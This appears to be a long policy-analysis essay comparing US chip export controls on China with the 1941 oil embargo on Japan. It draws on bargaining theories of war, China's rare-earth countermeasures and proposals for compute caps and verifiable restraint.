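At his post-war trial, Tojo described a meeting with the emperor on 29 November at which two former prime ministers, both admirals, advised against war even if the talks failed. According to *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, the government had considered asking the Soviet Union or the Vatican to mediate at some point, but had no definite plan for ending the war. Tojo had reason to portray the decision as reluctant, though admitting that the government had no such plan does not flatter him.

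The conference of 1 December approved the war, and Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's fleet, wanted to disable the American fleet for at least six months while Japanese forces conquered Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies.

### Why Japan's leaders preferred war

Japan could fight a much stronger country, or it could give up its conquests to get its oil back. Doing neither would only have postponed the choice until the oil ran out. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, describes a long debate between these "two repugnant alternatives". Many Americans at the time thought the attack was insane, but Russett (1967), in *Pearl Harbor*, considers it more useful to examine the alternatives Japanese leaders had in mind than to ask whether they were rational.

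Dale Copeland's theory of trade expectations explains why the choice arose when it did. A state that depends on trade is likely to keep the peace while it expects the trade to continue, and more likely to consider war when it expects to lose it. When each side tries to reduce its dependence, it can make the other more pessimistic about future trade, in what Copeland calls a "trade-security spiral". Japan's trade was still large in 1939, but each new American restriction gave its leaders more reason to expect to lose it.

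Monteiro and Debs accept that fear of economic decline contributed to the war, but object that it doesn't explain why Japan preferred a costly war to a poor peace, since the weakness that made Japan dependent also made it likely to lose. They argue that this weakness left Japan unable to bargain for secure supplies. The September briefing paper supports them, because it predicts that American demands would grow with American power.

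Japan is a less convincing example of a rising state that goes to war. Its economy had gained on America's over a decade, but its navy was about to fall far behind. In late 1941 it had 70 per cent of America's naval tonnage, and its planners expected the ratio to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 in 1943 and 30 in 1944. This was mainly because Congress had approved a huge shipbuilding programme in July 1940, a year before the oil embargo. In military terms, Japan was a declining state with a strong preventive motive of the kind Levy describes.

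Hold-up can explain why peace looked bad to Japan's leaders, but overconfidence also played a part and can explain why war looked bearable. In the invented case, a state with a 0.2 chance of winning goes to war only if the combined cost is below 30 per cent of unrestricted net output, and a fight to the finish would far exceed that. Japanese leaders did not expect to conquer the United States. They hoped to seize the western Pacific quickly, fortify it and inflict such heavy losses at each island that the Americans would settle. Many believed that Japan's fighting spirit would make up for its industrial weakness and that Americans were too soft and divided for a long war. The army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy. Yamamoto knew better, and warned in 1940 that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence beyond that.

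Record traces the war mainly to Japan's own expansion. Its leaders had left themselves to choose between war, surrender and poverty, and pride ruled out surrender. The political scientist Benjamin Fordham adds a domestic explanation in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), a discussion of Copeland's book. Copeland finds little sign that domestic pressure influenced decisions for war, but Fordham replies that it may have determined who made those decisions. Assassinations, among other things, had helped bring to power men who would risk a war they expected to lose in order to keep Japan a great power. Other leaders facing the same embargo might have withdrawn from China.

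American leaders also misjudged the situation. In the model, a denying state with nothing to gain from conquest should offer enough to prevent a war, and the United States did not want to take over Japan's economy. Roosevelt wanted to concentrate on Germany, and his military chiefs favoured restraint in the Pacific. But Acheson and other officials thought no rational Japanese leader would attack, so they saw little need for concessions. Roosevelt also feared that Japan would invade the Soviet Union while the Soviets were fighting Germany, and oil would have helped Japan to do so. The failure to reach a bargain therefore involved Fearon's problem of bad information as well as a commitment problem.

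### Growing dependence as a cause of war

Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) argue in *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* that the oil embargo was "at most the last straw". They think Japan attacked because it expected to become much more dependent on South-East Asia for oil, rubber and tin.

In the model, two states trade while bargaining over a political dispute. A state that loses its trading partner faces a one-off cost of finding another. If that cost is high but steady, the dependent state makes concessions and there is no war. If the cost is about to rise sharply, the dependent state knows it will soon have to concede much more, and may fight while it is still fairly independent.

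An invented example using their condition shows that a weak supplier is at greater risk of attack than a strong one. Suppose the disputed policy is worth 1 a year, trade is worth 0.4 a year to each state, and war costs each of them 0.1 a year. Three quarters of the gains from trade would survive a war. Replacing the supplier would cost the buyer 0.5 now, and there is an even chance each year that this cost will jump. With d = 0.9, if the supplier has a 0.2 chance of winning a war, the buyer attacks when it expects the replacement cost to rise by more than 1. If the supplier's chance is 0.8, the rise has to be more than about 2.3.

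A stronger supplier is therefore safer in this model, but Monteiro and Debs find that a stronger denying state is more likely to end up at war. The two models suit different parts of Japan's campaign. The Dutch could not defend their colony, so seizing its oil was an obvious way for Japan to avoid depending on them. Japan also attacked Pearl Harbor because its naval leaders were convinced that the United States would fight if Japan attacked the British, and they did not want to leave an intact American fleet on their flank. They may have been wrong about the American response, as Roosevelt could not be sure that Congress would go to war over European colonies.

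Benson and colleagues also find that restricting trade can prevent a war if it happens before dependence grows. In the example, the supplier would stop trading to avoid a coming war if less than half of the gains from trade would survive it. Copeland, by contrast, argues that a cut-off can cause war by making a dependent state expect the worst. The two views are compatible if the effect of a restriction depends on its timing. Limiting trade early keeps dependence from developing, while ending it late hurts a state that has no other supplier. By 1941 Japan had depended on American oil for years.

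Japan's leaders accepted the risk of war at the conference of 2 July, more than three weeks before the asset freeze, which gives Benson and colleagues some support. But one of their main pieces of evidence, a Japanese navy study of August 1940, counts against them, because it said that Japan would have to attack the Dutch East Indies *if* the United States cut off scrap iron and oil. They also write that Japan and the Dutch colony never stopped trading, although the Dutch joined the freeze in July 1941 and, according to the post-war Japanese account, refused to supply oil.

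### What the embargo changed

The conflict between Japan and the United States predated the oil embargo. Japan was already at war in China, allied with Germany and planning to expand southwards, and the embargo was a response to its occupation of southern Indochina. Yamamoto's staff had been preparing the Pearl Harbor attack since early 1941. The American naval programme would have given Japan a reason to fight soon even if the United States had kept selling it oil.

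The embargo made it impossible for Japan to wait. In March 1941 the navy had only a very rough study of an all-out war with Britain and the United States. By mid-August the army and navy had agreed on an outline plan to attack the Philippines and Malaya at the same time and then advance to the oil fields. Japan's deadlines that autumn came from falling fuel stocks, the weather and American rearmament. The embargo caused only the fuel shortage, but without that shortage a government that still hoped for an agreement could have kept negotiating into 1942. Japan might still have invaded the Dutch East Indies later, but an attack on the United States in December 1941 would have been much less likely.

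Washington made a settlement harder by demanding that Japan leave China in return for lifting the embargo, although it had never been willing to go to war over China. Record thinks the United States might have avoided war by accepting some Japanese control of Manchuria and north China. Such a deal would have harmed China, and Japanese leaders would have had to believe that Washington would still honor it once the American fleet was larger.

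The oil embargo was especially dangerous for two reasons. Japan's ships and aircraft burned oil every day, so its military strength was sure to decline while it negotiated. Japan's forces could also reach oil in territory that its owners could not defend. A state that cannot capture what it has been denied has less to gain from war, even if the denial hurts its economy just as badly.

One case cannot show how often denial leads to war. Fordham criticises Copeland for studying only crises, wars and the periods before them, which leaves out rivals that stayed at peace. Monteiro and Debs also rely mainly on wars. Their second case is Germany, which declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor. Germany's economy had grown from 31 per cent of America's in 1929 to 43 per cent in 1938. But American warships already had orders to fire on German ships in the western Atlantic, so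 Hitler had reason to expect war whatever happened to German trade.

The Soviet Union is a counterexample, since four decades of CoCom export controls did not provoke it to attack. Monteiro and Debs point out that it controlled a large economic bloc and traded little with the West, so denial could slow its growth less. It also had nuclear weapons throughout, which made war far more destructive for both sides. We cannot tell from the historical record which of these differences from Japan mattered more.

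## What chip denial gives China reason to do

In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), the investor Ray Dalio compared the chip controls with the oil embargo on Japan: "Chips is like oil back then." The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* makes the same comparison but supports the controls. ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, finds parallels in Japan's pursuit of self-reliance and the quarrels among officials over how to apply export controls.

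### China in 2026 and Japan in 1941

| | Japan in 1941 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the denied good | Oil powered ships and aircraft | Advanced chips train and run large AI models |
| Time until supplies run out | 18 to 24 months, less in a major campaign | Installed chips keep working for years |
| Substitutes at home | About a tenth of its oil | Chinese chips, in smaller numbers and of lower quality |
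| Economy compared with America's | 23 per cent | More than 60 per cent at market exchange rates |
| Nuclear weapons | Neither side had them | Both sides have them |
| What a war could capture | Oil fields | Chip factories that would probably not survive the war |

Unlike Japan's fleet, which could not sail without oil, China's armed forces can fight without the newest AI chips. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Sam Bresnick (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology draws on a study of thousands of Chinese military procurement documents. They include requests for drone swarms, satellite-targeting algorithms and software to help commanders make decisions, which could help compensate for an inexperienced officer corps. Many of these uses need advanced chips, but some, especially image recognition, do not. Chip denial therefore mainly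 affects how fast China's forces improve.

The embargo also gave Japan a deadline, whereas chip denial gives China no similar one because China's computing power still grows every year. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out, but that limits only the production of new chips.

Japan also lost much more of its trade than China has. Historian Edward Miller, cited by ThePrint, writes that the sanctions cut Japan off from the banking system and from four-fifths of its oil and steel. Chinese companies can still buy oil, food and most machinery abroad, and sell most of what they make.

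The analogy is strongest in what each government expected. Japanese officials expected the United States to demand more as it grew stronger. According to Bresnick, Beijing knows that Washington could restrict China's access to advanced chips at any time, and a temporary pause does not change that. American computing power is also growing faster than China's, much as American shipyards were outbuilding Japan's. Japan's planners could count warships, but nobody knows how much a wider gap in compute would change the odds of winning a war.

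### What Monteiro and Debs expected

In 2018, four years before the first chip controls, Monteiro and Debs applied their theory to the United States and China. They thought that China's dependence on foreign markets "could present a problem for peace", despite its large and growing home market. But they expected economic relations to remain a force for peace as long as nuclear weapons made war extremely destructive and restricting China's access to markets was very costly for Washington. China's membership in the World Trade Organization added to that cost.

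The chip controls have not changed the first condition. In the invented hold-up example, a denied state with a 0.4 chance of winning went to war only if war would cost the two states together less than 17 per cent of unrestricted net output per period. That example assumed the denying state could hold up the whole economy. If chip denial affects only a tenth of China's output, the limit falls to 1.7 per cent, and even a conventional war would probably cost more than that.

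The controls did show that the second condition was weaker than it looked. Washington restricted one vital product on national security grounds despite China's WTO membership. Monteiro and Debs wrote about market access in general, which remains costly to restrict. But they also warned that institutions could make hold-up worse if they helped the leading state organise others to exclude a rival. The United States has done something similar outside the WTO by pressing Japan and the Netherlands to limit sales of chipmaking machines.

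China has since restricted exports of rare earths, which makes chip denial more damaging to Washington. These restrictions protect China less reliably than trade rules would, because they work only while American companies have no other supplier.

Monteiro and Debs also think Britain was unlikely to restrain America's rise in the late nineteenth century, partly because the United States already had a sphere of influence in the Americas. China has no comparable source of advanced chips, but the most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims.

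### Taiwan's factories and the cost of war

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design for AI. The analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026 that only some come from its Arizona plant, and that those have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so the United States cannot quickly end its dependence on Taiwan.

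China has depended on Taiwanese chips too. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* uses "silicon shield" for the idea that this dependence deters a Chinese attack. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, from February 2025, argues that successive American bans have weakened the shield, because Chinese companies have learned to manage with domestic chips while the American AI industry relies completely on Taiwan. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* adds that Chinese leaders might conclude that a war would hurt the American economy more than their own, and so become more willing to start one.

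American policy is only one reason for the shield's decline. China can also make large numbers of older kinds of chip, which meet most of the demand from makers of cars, appliances and industrial equipment (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026, *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*). It would probably have built many of the factories for these older chips even without the controls on AI chips.

Thompson also argues that chip denial could give China more to gain from an attack. He thinks China has been able to wait because its military and industrial position improves every year relative to its opponents'. If the United States alone were about to acquire decisive military AI, waiting would become dangerous, and China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board", which it could do with missiles, without invading. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise warns that Beijing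 might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to building AGI with TSMC chips.

This would be a preventive attack by the denied state. It differs from Japan's plan to capture oil because China could deprive the United States of the chip factories much more easily than it could use them itself. Thompson notes that chip factories are vulnerable in wars. Even undamaged ones would need foreign machines, parts and engineers.

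A strike would have a large effect because so many AI chips are new. The world's AI computing power recently grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If it would otherwise have kept growing at that rate, a strike that stopped all new supply would leave the stock a year later at about 38 per cent of what it would have been. American companies' lead would stop growing, but they would keep the chips they had already installed, so China could catch up only as fast as its own factories allowed. A strike would come too late if the existing chips were enough to reach the decisive capability.

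Others think Beijing's decision depends mainly on politics and the wider costs of war. The People's Republic claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed. A Stimson Center analysis holds that Chinese leaders have long understood that, unless Taiwan made a serious move towards formal independence, an attack would be disastrous for their economy and bring international sanctions. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes Xi Jinping as determined to gain political control of Taiwan but inclined to use pressure short of war, such as surrounding the island with military operations or interfering with its shipping.

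Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing values control of Taiwan at 10 and gives itself an even chance of success, so it expects to gain 5 from a war. It also expects losses of 8, including 1 from losing Taiwanese chips. If American controls have already cut off those chips, the losses from war fall to 7 and Beijing still does not attack. The controls would change its decision only if the total losses, including the chips, would otherwise have been between 5 and 6. An extra gain from disabling TSMC would likewise matter only if the decision were close, unless Chinese leaders expect American AI to be decisive, in which case that gain could be very large.

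Thompson's remedy is to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and have TSMC make their own designs, while tightening the ban on chipmaking machines. China would then depend on Taiwan again. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023) also considers whether restricting machines and design tools could deter Beijing by prolonging its reliance on imported chips. Since January 2026 American policy has moved partway towards Thompson's plan, but Beijing has limited its companies' purchases. Thompson concedes that his plan would remove a restraint on Chinese AI.

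### Evidence from Ukraine's break with Russia

In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) estimate how weaker trade ties affected the risk of war between Russia and Ukraine. In their model, two countries can settle a dispute if one compensates the other, but each leader privately knows how much a war would hurt their own side and has a reason to understate it, since doing so can win better terms. If both understate it too much, the talks fail and war follows. This is Fearon's private-information problem, and the model includes no power shift.

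The chance of peace equals the square of what the two countries together would lose in a war, divided by the square of a constant, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Mayer and colleagues measure this loss in consumption and set the constant so that the chance of peace just reaches 100 per cent in 1995, shortly after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine halved its imports from Russia. In the model, this reduced Ukraine's losses in a full-scale war by nearly two percentage points of consumption, but raised the probability of war by more than five points. The estimated chance of peace in 2021 was 94 per cent, and by the formula, the joint loss from war needs to fall only 3 per cent below its 1995 level to produce that figure. The estimate is very sensitive to the assumption that the joint loss in 1995 was only just large enough to make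 peace certain. If it was larger than that, the same decoupling might not have raised the probability of war.

In the same model, if Western governments had credibly threatened in 2021 to impose their 2022 sanctions only if Russia invaded, the chance of peace would have risen to 97.5 per cent. Threatening the larger 2024 package would have raised it to nearly 100 per cent. Imposing the sanctions whether or not Russia invaded would have slightly reduced the chance of peace, because Russia would already have lost the trade and had less to lose by fighting.

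Chip restrictions apply in peacetime, so China cannot avoid them by remaining peaceful. The alternative would be to sell chips and threaten to stop if China attacked Taiwan, but China could stockpile chips and keep using them after a cut-off. Rented chips would suit such a threat better because their owners could disconnect Chinese users at once, but the November 2026 rule restricts this access in peacetime.

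The result for Ukraine applies only loosely to chips. Chip denial affects a small part of US-China trade, so it changes how much consumption either country would lose in a war much less than a general break in trade would. The model also leaves out the main purpose of the controls, limiting China's military power. And Ukraine cut its trade after Russia had attacked it, so the fall in trade and the later war may share a cause. The estimate comes from a simulation and does not measure how often countries that stopped trading went to war.

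*The Fragmentation Paradox* (2025), an earlier paper by the same economists, applied a similar model to the United States and China. As trade grew after 1995, both countries stood to lose more from a war, and the estimated probability of war was very close to zero in most years. But trade also shifted bargaining power towards China. In the mid-1990s, China made concessions worth 0.2 per cent of American consumption to keep the peace, and by 2015 it made none. Higher American tariffs would reduce American dependence on China and improve Washington's bargaining position, but they would also raise the risk of war.

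In their main scenario, the best American tariff on Chinese goods is 8 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if one ignores the risk of war. The higher tariff is best only if the chance of resolving disputes peacefully is below 60 per cent. VoxTalk's *The Safety Paradox* reports Méjean's estimate that raising tariffs by 20 percentage points increases the probability of war by 2 per cent. That increase would be substantial if it means two percentage points, but negligible if it means 2 per cent of a probability already near zero.

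Historical data also suggest that trade makes war less likely. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* reports a study of the growth in trade caused by cheaper air transport. Each doubling of trade between two countries reduced the probability of militarised conflict between them by roughly 30 per cent, with the largest effects in East and South-East Asia. Halting sales of one product would cut trade between the United States and China by far less than half, so the evidence is a stronger reason to keep chip denial from growing into a general trade war than to avoid chip denial itself.

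### Substitution at home and chips abroad

Bresnick describes China's strategy as a portfolio, in which the government funds a domestic chip industry while companies keep using foreign chips where they can. The government has told data centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. Officials have reportedly told AI developers to use Chinese chips for running models, while considering whether to allow Nvidia's H200s for advanced research. Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, has released a model trained on domestic chips.

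Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba also train models in data centres outside China. Bresnick thinks China's armed forces benefit from foreign chips both by buying them through third-party distributors and by using models that Chinese companies trained on them. DeepSeek, for example, appears repeatedly in military procurement documents.

He thinks stricter controls would add little to Beijing's long-standing drive for self-sufficiency. But he also calls them "a delaying tactic" that would give the American armed forces time to adapt.

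China's other options weaken the comparison with Japan, which could not reach another supplier without fighting. Those options depend partly on American policy. If Washington closed off foreign data centres and smuggling routes while Chinese factories were still far behind, China would have fewer ways to respond short of war, though it could still use its rare earths as leverage.

### Rare earths

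Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China controls more than 60 per cent of their mining and 90 per cent of their processing worldwide, according to Natalucci and Rebucci, who call this position a "second-strike capability" in the technology conflict. Japan had no comparable hold over the United States in 1941, when its main export to America was raw silk.

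| Date | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Stops approving, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| 4 April 2025 | Requires export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium |
| 9 October 2025 | Announces controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths |
| 7 November 2025 | Suspends the October controls until 10 November 2026 |
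| 9 November 2025 | Suspends the ban on gallium, germanium and the other materials until 27 November 2026 |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027 |
| 24 November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the ban on gallium and the other materials to 27 January 2027 |

China's measures of December 2024, recorded by the law firm Pillsbury, came in the same week as the second round of American tightening of chip controls. The export licence requirements of April 2025 followed President Trump's new tariffs, so they were not mainly a response to chip denial. China never suspended them, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports, and exporters still need approval case by case.

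The October 2025 controls resembled the American ones more closely. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), from China's commerce ministry, required Chinese approval for exports of certain goods made outside China if they contained even traces of specified Chinese rare earths. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rules singled out the development and production of advanced chips, the machines that make them, and AI with potential military uses.

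China's commerce ministry called its rare earth export controls "a legitimate action" to refine the country's export control system, and cited the military uses of rare earths. Its spokesperson also blamed Washington, complaining in remarks carried by the Gansu government's *China defends rare earth export controls* that the United States had introduced a string of new restrictions within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid. One extended American restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. According to China Daily, the ministry promised "resolute measures" if the United States continued, but also offered to manage differences through dialogue.

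China's clearest gain was the suspension of the affiliates rule. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, and in November China paused the October controls for a year, as CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) reported. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for the same period. Both suspensions now end on 10 January 2027, which strongly suggests that each government is keeping its measure available in case the other reinstates its own. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the latest Chinese extension as part of negotiations for a lasting trade deal.

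Bresnick credits rare earths with a larger effect, writing that Beijing's controls "spooked" Washington into easing its technology policy, including its restrictions on AI chips. The timing fits, since the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips came after the October controls. But Nvidia also wanted the sales, and some officials believed that selling chips would keep China dependent on American technology, so rare earths may not have been decisive. China did not get Washington to lift its restrictions on the newest chips, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking machines.

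The threat also did not prevent the American rule on remote access in November 2026. On 17 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said it hoped to resolve differences through consultation.

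A week later the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium exports. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) presents this as an effort to preserve the truce after another meeting between Xi and Trump. China's restraint is some evidence against a near-term motive for war. Public statements alone would not be evidence, since Japan's diplomats were still negotiating in late November 1941.

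China can also lose this leverage by using it. The Cairo Review's essay predicts that Western countries will rebuild supply chains for rare earths and other critical minerals, much as Chinese companies are replacing American chips. If they succeed before China can make enough advanced chips, Washington could tighten chip denial with less harm to itself, and China would have lost its strongest response short of force.

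## Whether either side can make a believable promise

Slowing a power shift does not make either side's promises more believable. China would still have to promise not to exploit whatever strength it gains later, and the United States would have to promise not to use its lead in AI to dominate China. If China accepted limits in return for chips, the United States would also have to promise to keep selling the chips. Each promise is easy to make now but would matter only later, when the government that made it might gain by breaking it.

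### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't solve the commitment problem by limiting its own growth. Its promise to show restraint once it is strong is hard to believe, but if it scraps its battleships, it cannot use them next year, whatever its leaders want by then. In his model, two states bargain over territory and over the resources that decide who would win a war. If they can freely divide both, they never fight, however large or fast the power shift would otherwise be.

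In the running example, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.70 to 0.50, and the rising state is left with 2. Suppose the rising state instead gives up enough capability that the chance falls only to 0.66 and stays there. Peace is then worth up to 6.04 to the declining state and war is worth 6, so it doesn't attack. The rising state gives up 16 of the 20 percentage points it could have gained, but it ends up with about 4 instead of 2. It also ended up with about 4 under denial on the five-year schedule, but the denying state had to pay for the controls and keep them working.

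Chadefaux finds several cases of such restraint. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the First World War the United States was on course to overtake the British fleet, and Japan was also building quickly. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy accepted limits on their navies, which involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that restraint is more common than the record shows, because a state that expects its growth to alarm others may quietly hold back.

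The solution fails if the source of power is something a state cannot hand over, such as knowledge, training or experience. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such assets usually need material ones to be useful in a war. The solution can also fail if the source of power comes only in large, indivisible units, since a state cannot give up half of its first nuclear weapon. Its rival attacks if it concedes too little, but a state that concedes too much then has reason to fear the future itself.

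Wealth is a harder problem because limiting an asset that produces both income and military power is expensive. Chadefaux remarks that China, for example, might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. He shows that war is possible in such cases if the rising state cares less about the future than its rival does. An impatient rising state refuses the large immediate loss that a patient one could accept because it expects to recover.

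Other countries and domestic politics can also make it hard for a state to promise believably. A state that disarms to satisfy one rival is weaker against all the others. In 1930 a gunman shot Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after his government had signed a second naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians considered a betrayal. He died of his wounds the next year. In 1934 a later Japanese government gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty.

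### Caps on compute

Compute meets some of Chadefaux's conditions well. Governments can divide it into small amounts, so they could in principle set a cap at whatever level both sides would accept. They can also count it, at least roughly, from chip sales and satellite images of data centres. Algorithms are harder to track because they fit on a hard drive or in a researcher's memory. Military use is hardest to check, because the same chips can do civilian work.

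A rough count may not be good enough. ChinaTalk's high estimate of China's chip stock is more than twice its low estimate, partly because nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many chips Chinese firms rent abroad. A cap on Chinese compute would therefore need the cooperation of Malaysia, Singapore and the American cloud companies. Inspections could narrow the range, but China would have to allow them.

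A cap on chips also limits a country's power less as its algorithms improve. Chadefaux suggests modelling power as Mᵃ × I¹⁻ᵃ, where M is material capability, I is immaterial capability and a is the weight of the material part. Suppose M is chips and I is the efficiency of a country's algorithms. If the two count equally, a country whose algorithms become twice as efficient must give up half its chips to stay at the same level of power. If chips have a weight of only a third, it must give up three quarters. No government is likely to agree to cuts this large each time its algorithms improve that much. A cap on the ratio between the two countries' compute would avoid the need for such cuts as long as their algorithms improved at the same pace.

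If a deal sets a ratio, the theory implies that the rising state should be the one to hold back, and on compute that is currently the United States. In the 1922 treaty, America likewise gave up a fleet that would have been larger than Britain's. A comparable deal today would restrain American data centres more than Chinese ones. Chadefaux also guesses that the most dangerous pair is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, because autocrats can plan further ahead, while admitting that nobody can measure a government's patience. China and the United States are such a pair if compute is what matters.

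Counting chips would settle only part of what each side needs to know. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not be used against it and that there are no others. Tracking large amounts of compute helps show that there are no others, by ruling out secret data centres big enough to train a leading model. Checking the known systems requires inspecting the models themselves, which developers want to keep secret. A model's refusal to help with an attack is weak evidence, because anyone with a full copy of the model can cheaply retrain it to comply. Inspectors would have to show that nobody had changed it since their last visit.

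Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They describe a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race anyway. If they are right, verification alone could stop the race. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and play no part in the ordinary economy, and inspections have worked under those conditions before. That was a reasonable guess in December 2024, but the companies that train the most capable models also sell them to the public. Vaynman and Volpe's opposite view, that military and civilian AI look almost identical from outside, fits the present industry better.

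A cap is also a promise, and its value depends on how quickly a state could break it. In Chadefaux's model, an agreed division of resources lasts until the next round of bargaining. An agreement to scrap battleships comes close to this, because replacing them takes years. A government that had to build new data centres to exceed a cap would need about two years, judging by Horinger, and its rival would see the construction. If it had only switched its chips off, it could exceed the cap within days. A durable cap would probably have to limit how many chips a country possesses, and that limit would make it expensive.

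### American promises not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest start from a hard case, in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can get its way against any rival and stay in that position. They doubt that such an advantage is likely to be possible, but a rival might still attack first if it feared the United States would gain one. They ask how an American government could show that it would not use the advantage to threaten another country's survival.

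The United States could not reassure China by spending money on a gesture of goodwill, because an aggressive American government would be willing to spend more on it than a restrained one. This result follows from Patell and Guest's model, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 8 from dominating China, and the United States would lose 2 if China launched a preventive attack. The aggressive government would pay up to 10 to be left alone, since it would avoid the attack and be able to dominate China. A restrained government would pay only up to 2, to avoid the attack.

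A penalty for breaking the promise can work if it is at least 8. Damage to America's reputation would probably be too small a penalty. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

Patell and Guest therefore consider having a third party hold American property and keep it if the United States broke its promise. They think chips are a promising choice. The United States could house a large number of them in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after an American attack on a rival. But a government strong enough to dominate China might be able to take the chips back, or might by then consider them a small loss. The United States would also have to send its best chips to just the kind of country its export controls are meant to keep them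 out of.

Other measures would remove the option of attacking. One is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after the other side has attacked. If such weapons made up most of the American arsenal, a first strike would probably fail. But China would have to inspect the weapons and be sure that the United States had no others. The shield would also need to recognise an attack reliably. An American commander might trick it into unlocking for a first strike, and a Chinese commander might trick it into staying locked. Patell and Guest call both ideas speculative and far outside normal policy.

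Any American promise of restraint faces two difficulties. First, AI could change the government's incentives to keep it. A penalty that looks enormous today may matter little to a country whose economy AI has made many times larger, or that no longer needs other countries' goodwill. Second, a president who sincerely intends to show restraint cannot guarantee how a successor will behave, or even how the same officials would behave with power that nobody has held before.

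More ordinary steps, such as Congress requiring a president to consult it before using force, would help a little. A 2014 bill that never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A strike by autonomous weapons lasting an afternoon might meet neither condition. Patell and Guest also warn that rules about AI weapons could convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

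Partial reassurance may still be enough. Suppose attacking would do China 2 units of harm and being dominated would do it 10. If Chinese leaders were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, they would attack if they thought the chance of the United States misusing it was above 20 per cent. If they saw an even chance that such an advantage was possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it if so, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent. They might also expect to catch up, and then the American promise would need to hold only until they did. The longer chip denial keeps China behind, the longer the promise has to hold.

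Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes a more modest exchange, in which the United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI programme. He is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which each state would deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for pledges to work alone, so he would combine them with better intelligence and more resilient data centres. A promise not to attack is easier to believe when an attack would achieve little. Washington could make this pledge without selling China any chips, but the pledge would give China no assurance against further chip controls.

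### What containment can reveal about a rival

A declining state may also misjudge a rival that means no harm. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* (2018) models two states that don't know whether their interests conflict. If the declining state adopts limited containment, a hostile rising state has less to gain from pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes strong enough evidence of good intentions to dissuade the declining state from war, even when the power shift is large. In the model, preventive war makes sense only when the declining state knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own.

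An invented example shows how containment could have this effect. A hostile rising state can gain 3 by behaving aggressively now, or pretend to be friendly, grow undisturbed and gain 5 later. It therefore pretends, and the declining state learns nothing from its cooperation. If containment reduces the later gain to 2, the hostile state gains more by being aggressive now. Suppose the declining state initially puts the chance that its rival is hostile at 50 per cent. Suppose also that friendly states always cooperate and that containment leads four out of five hostile ones to stop pretending. If the declining state then sees cooperation, it can lower its estimate to about 17 per cent.

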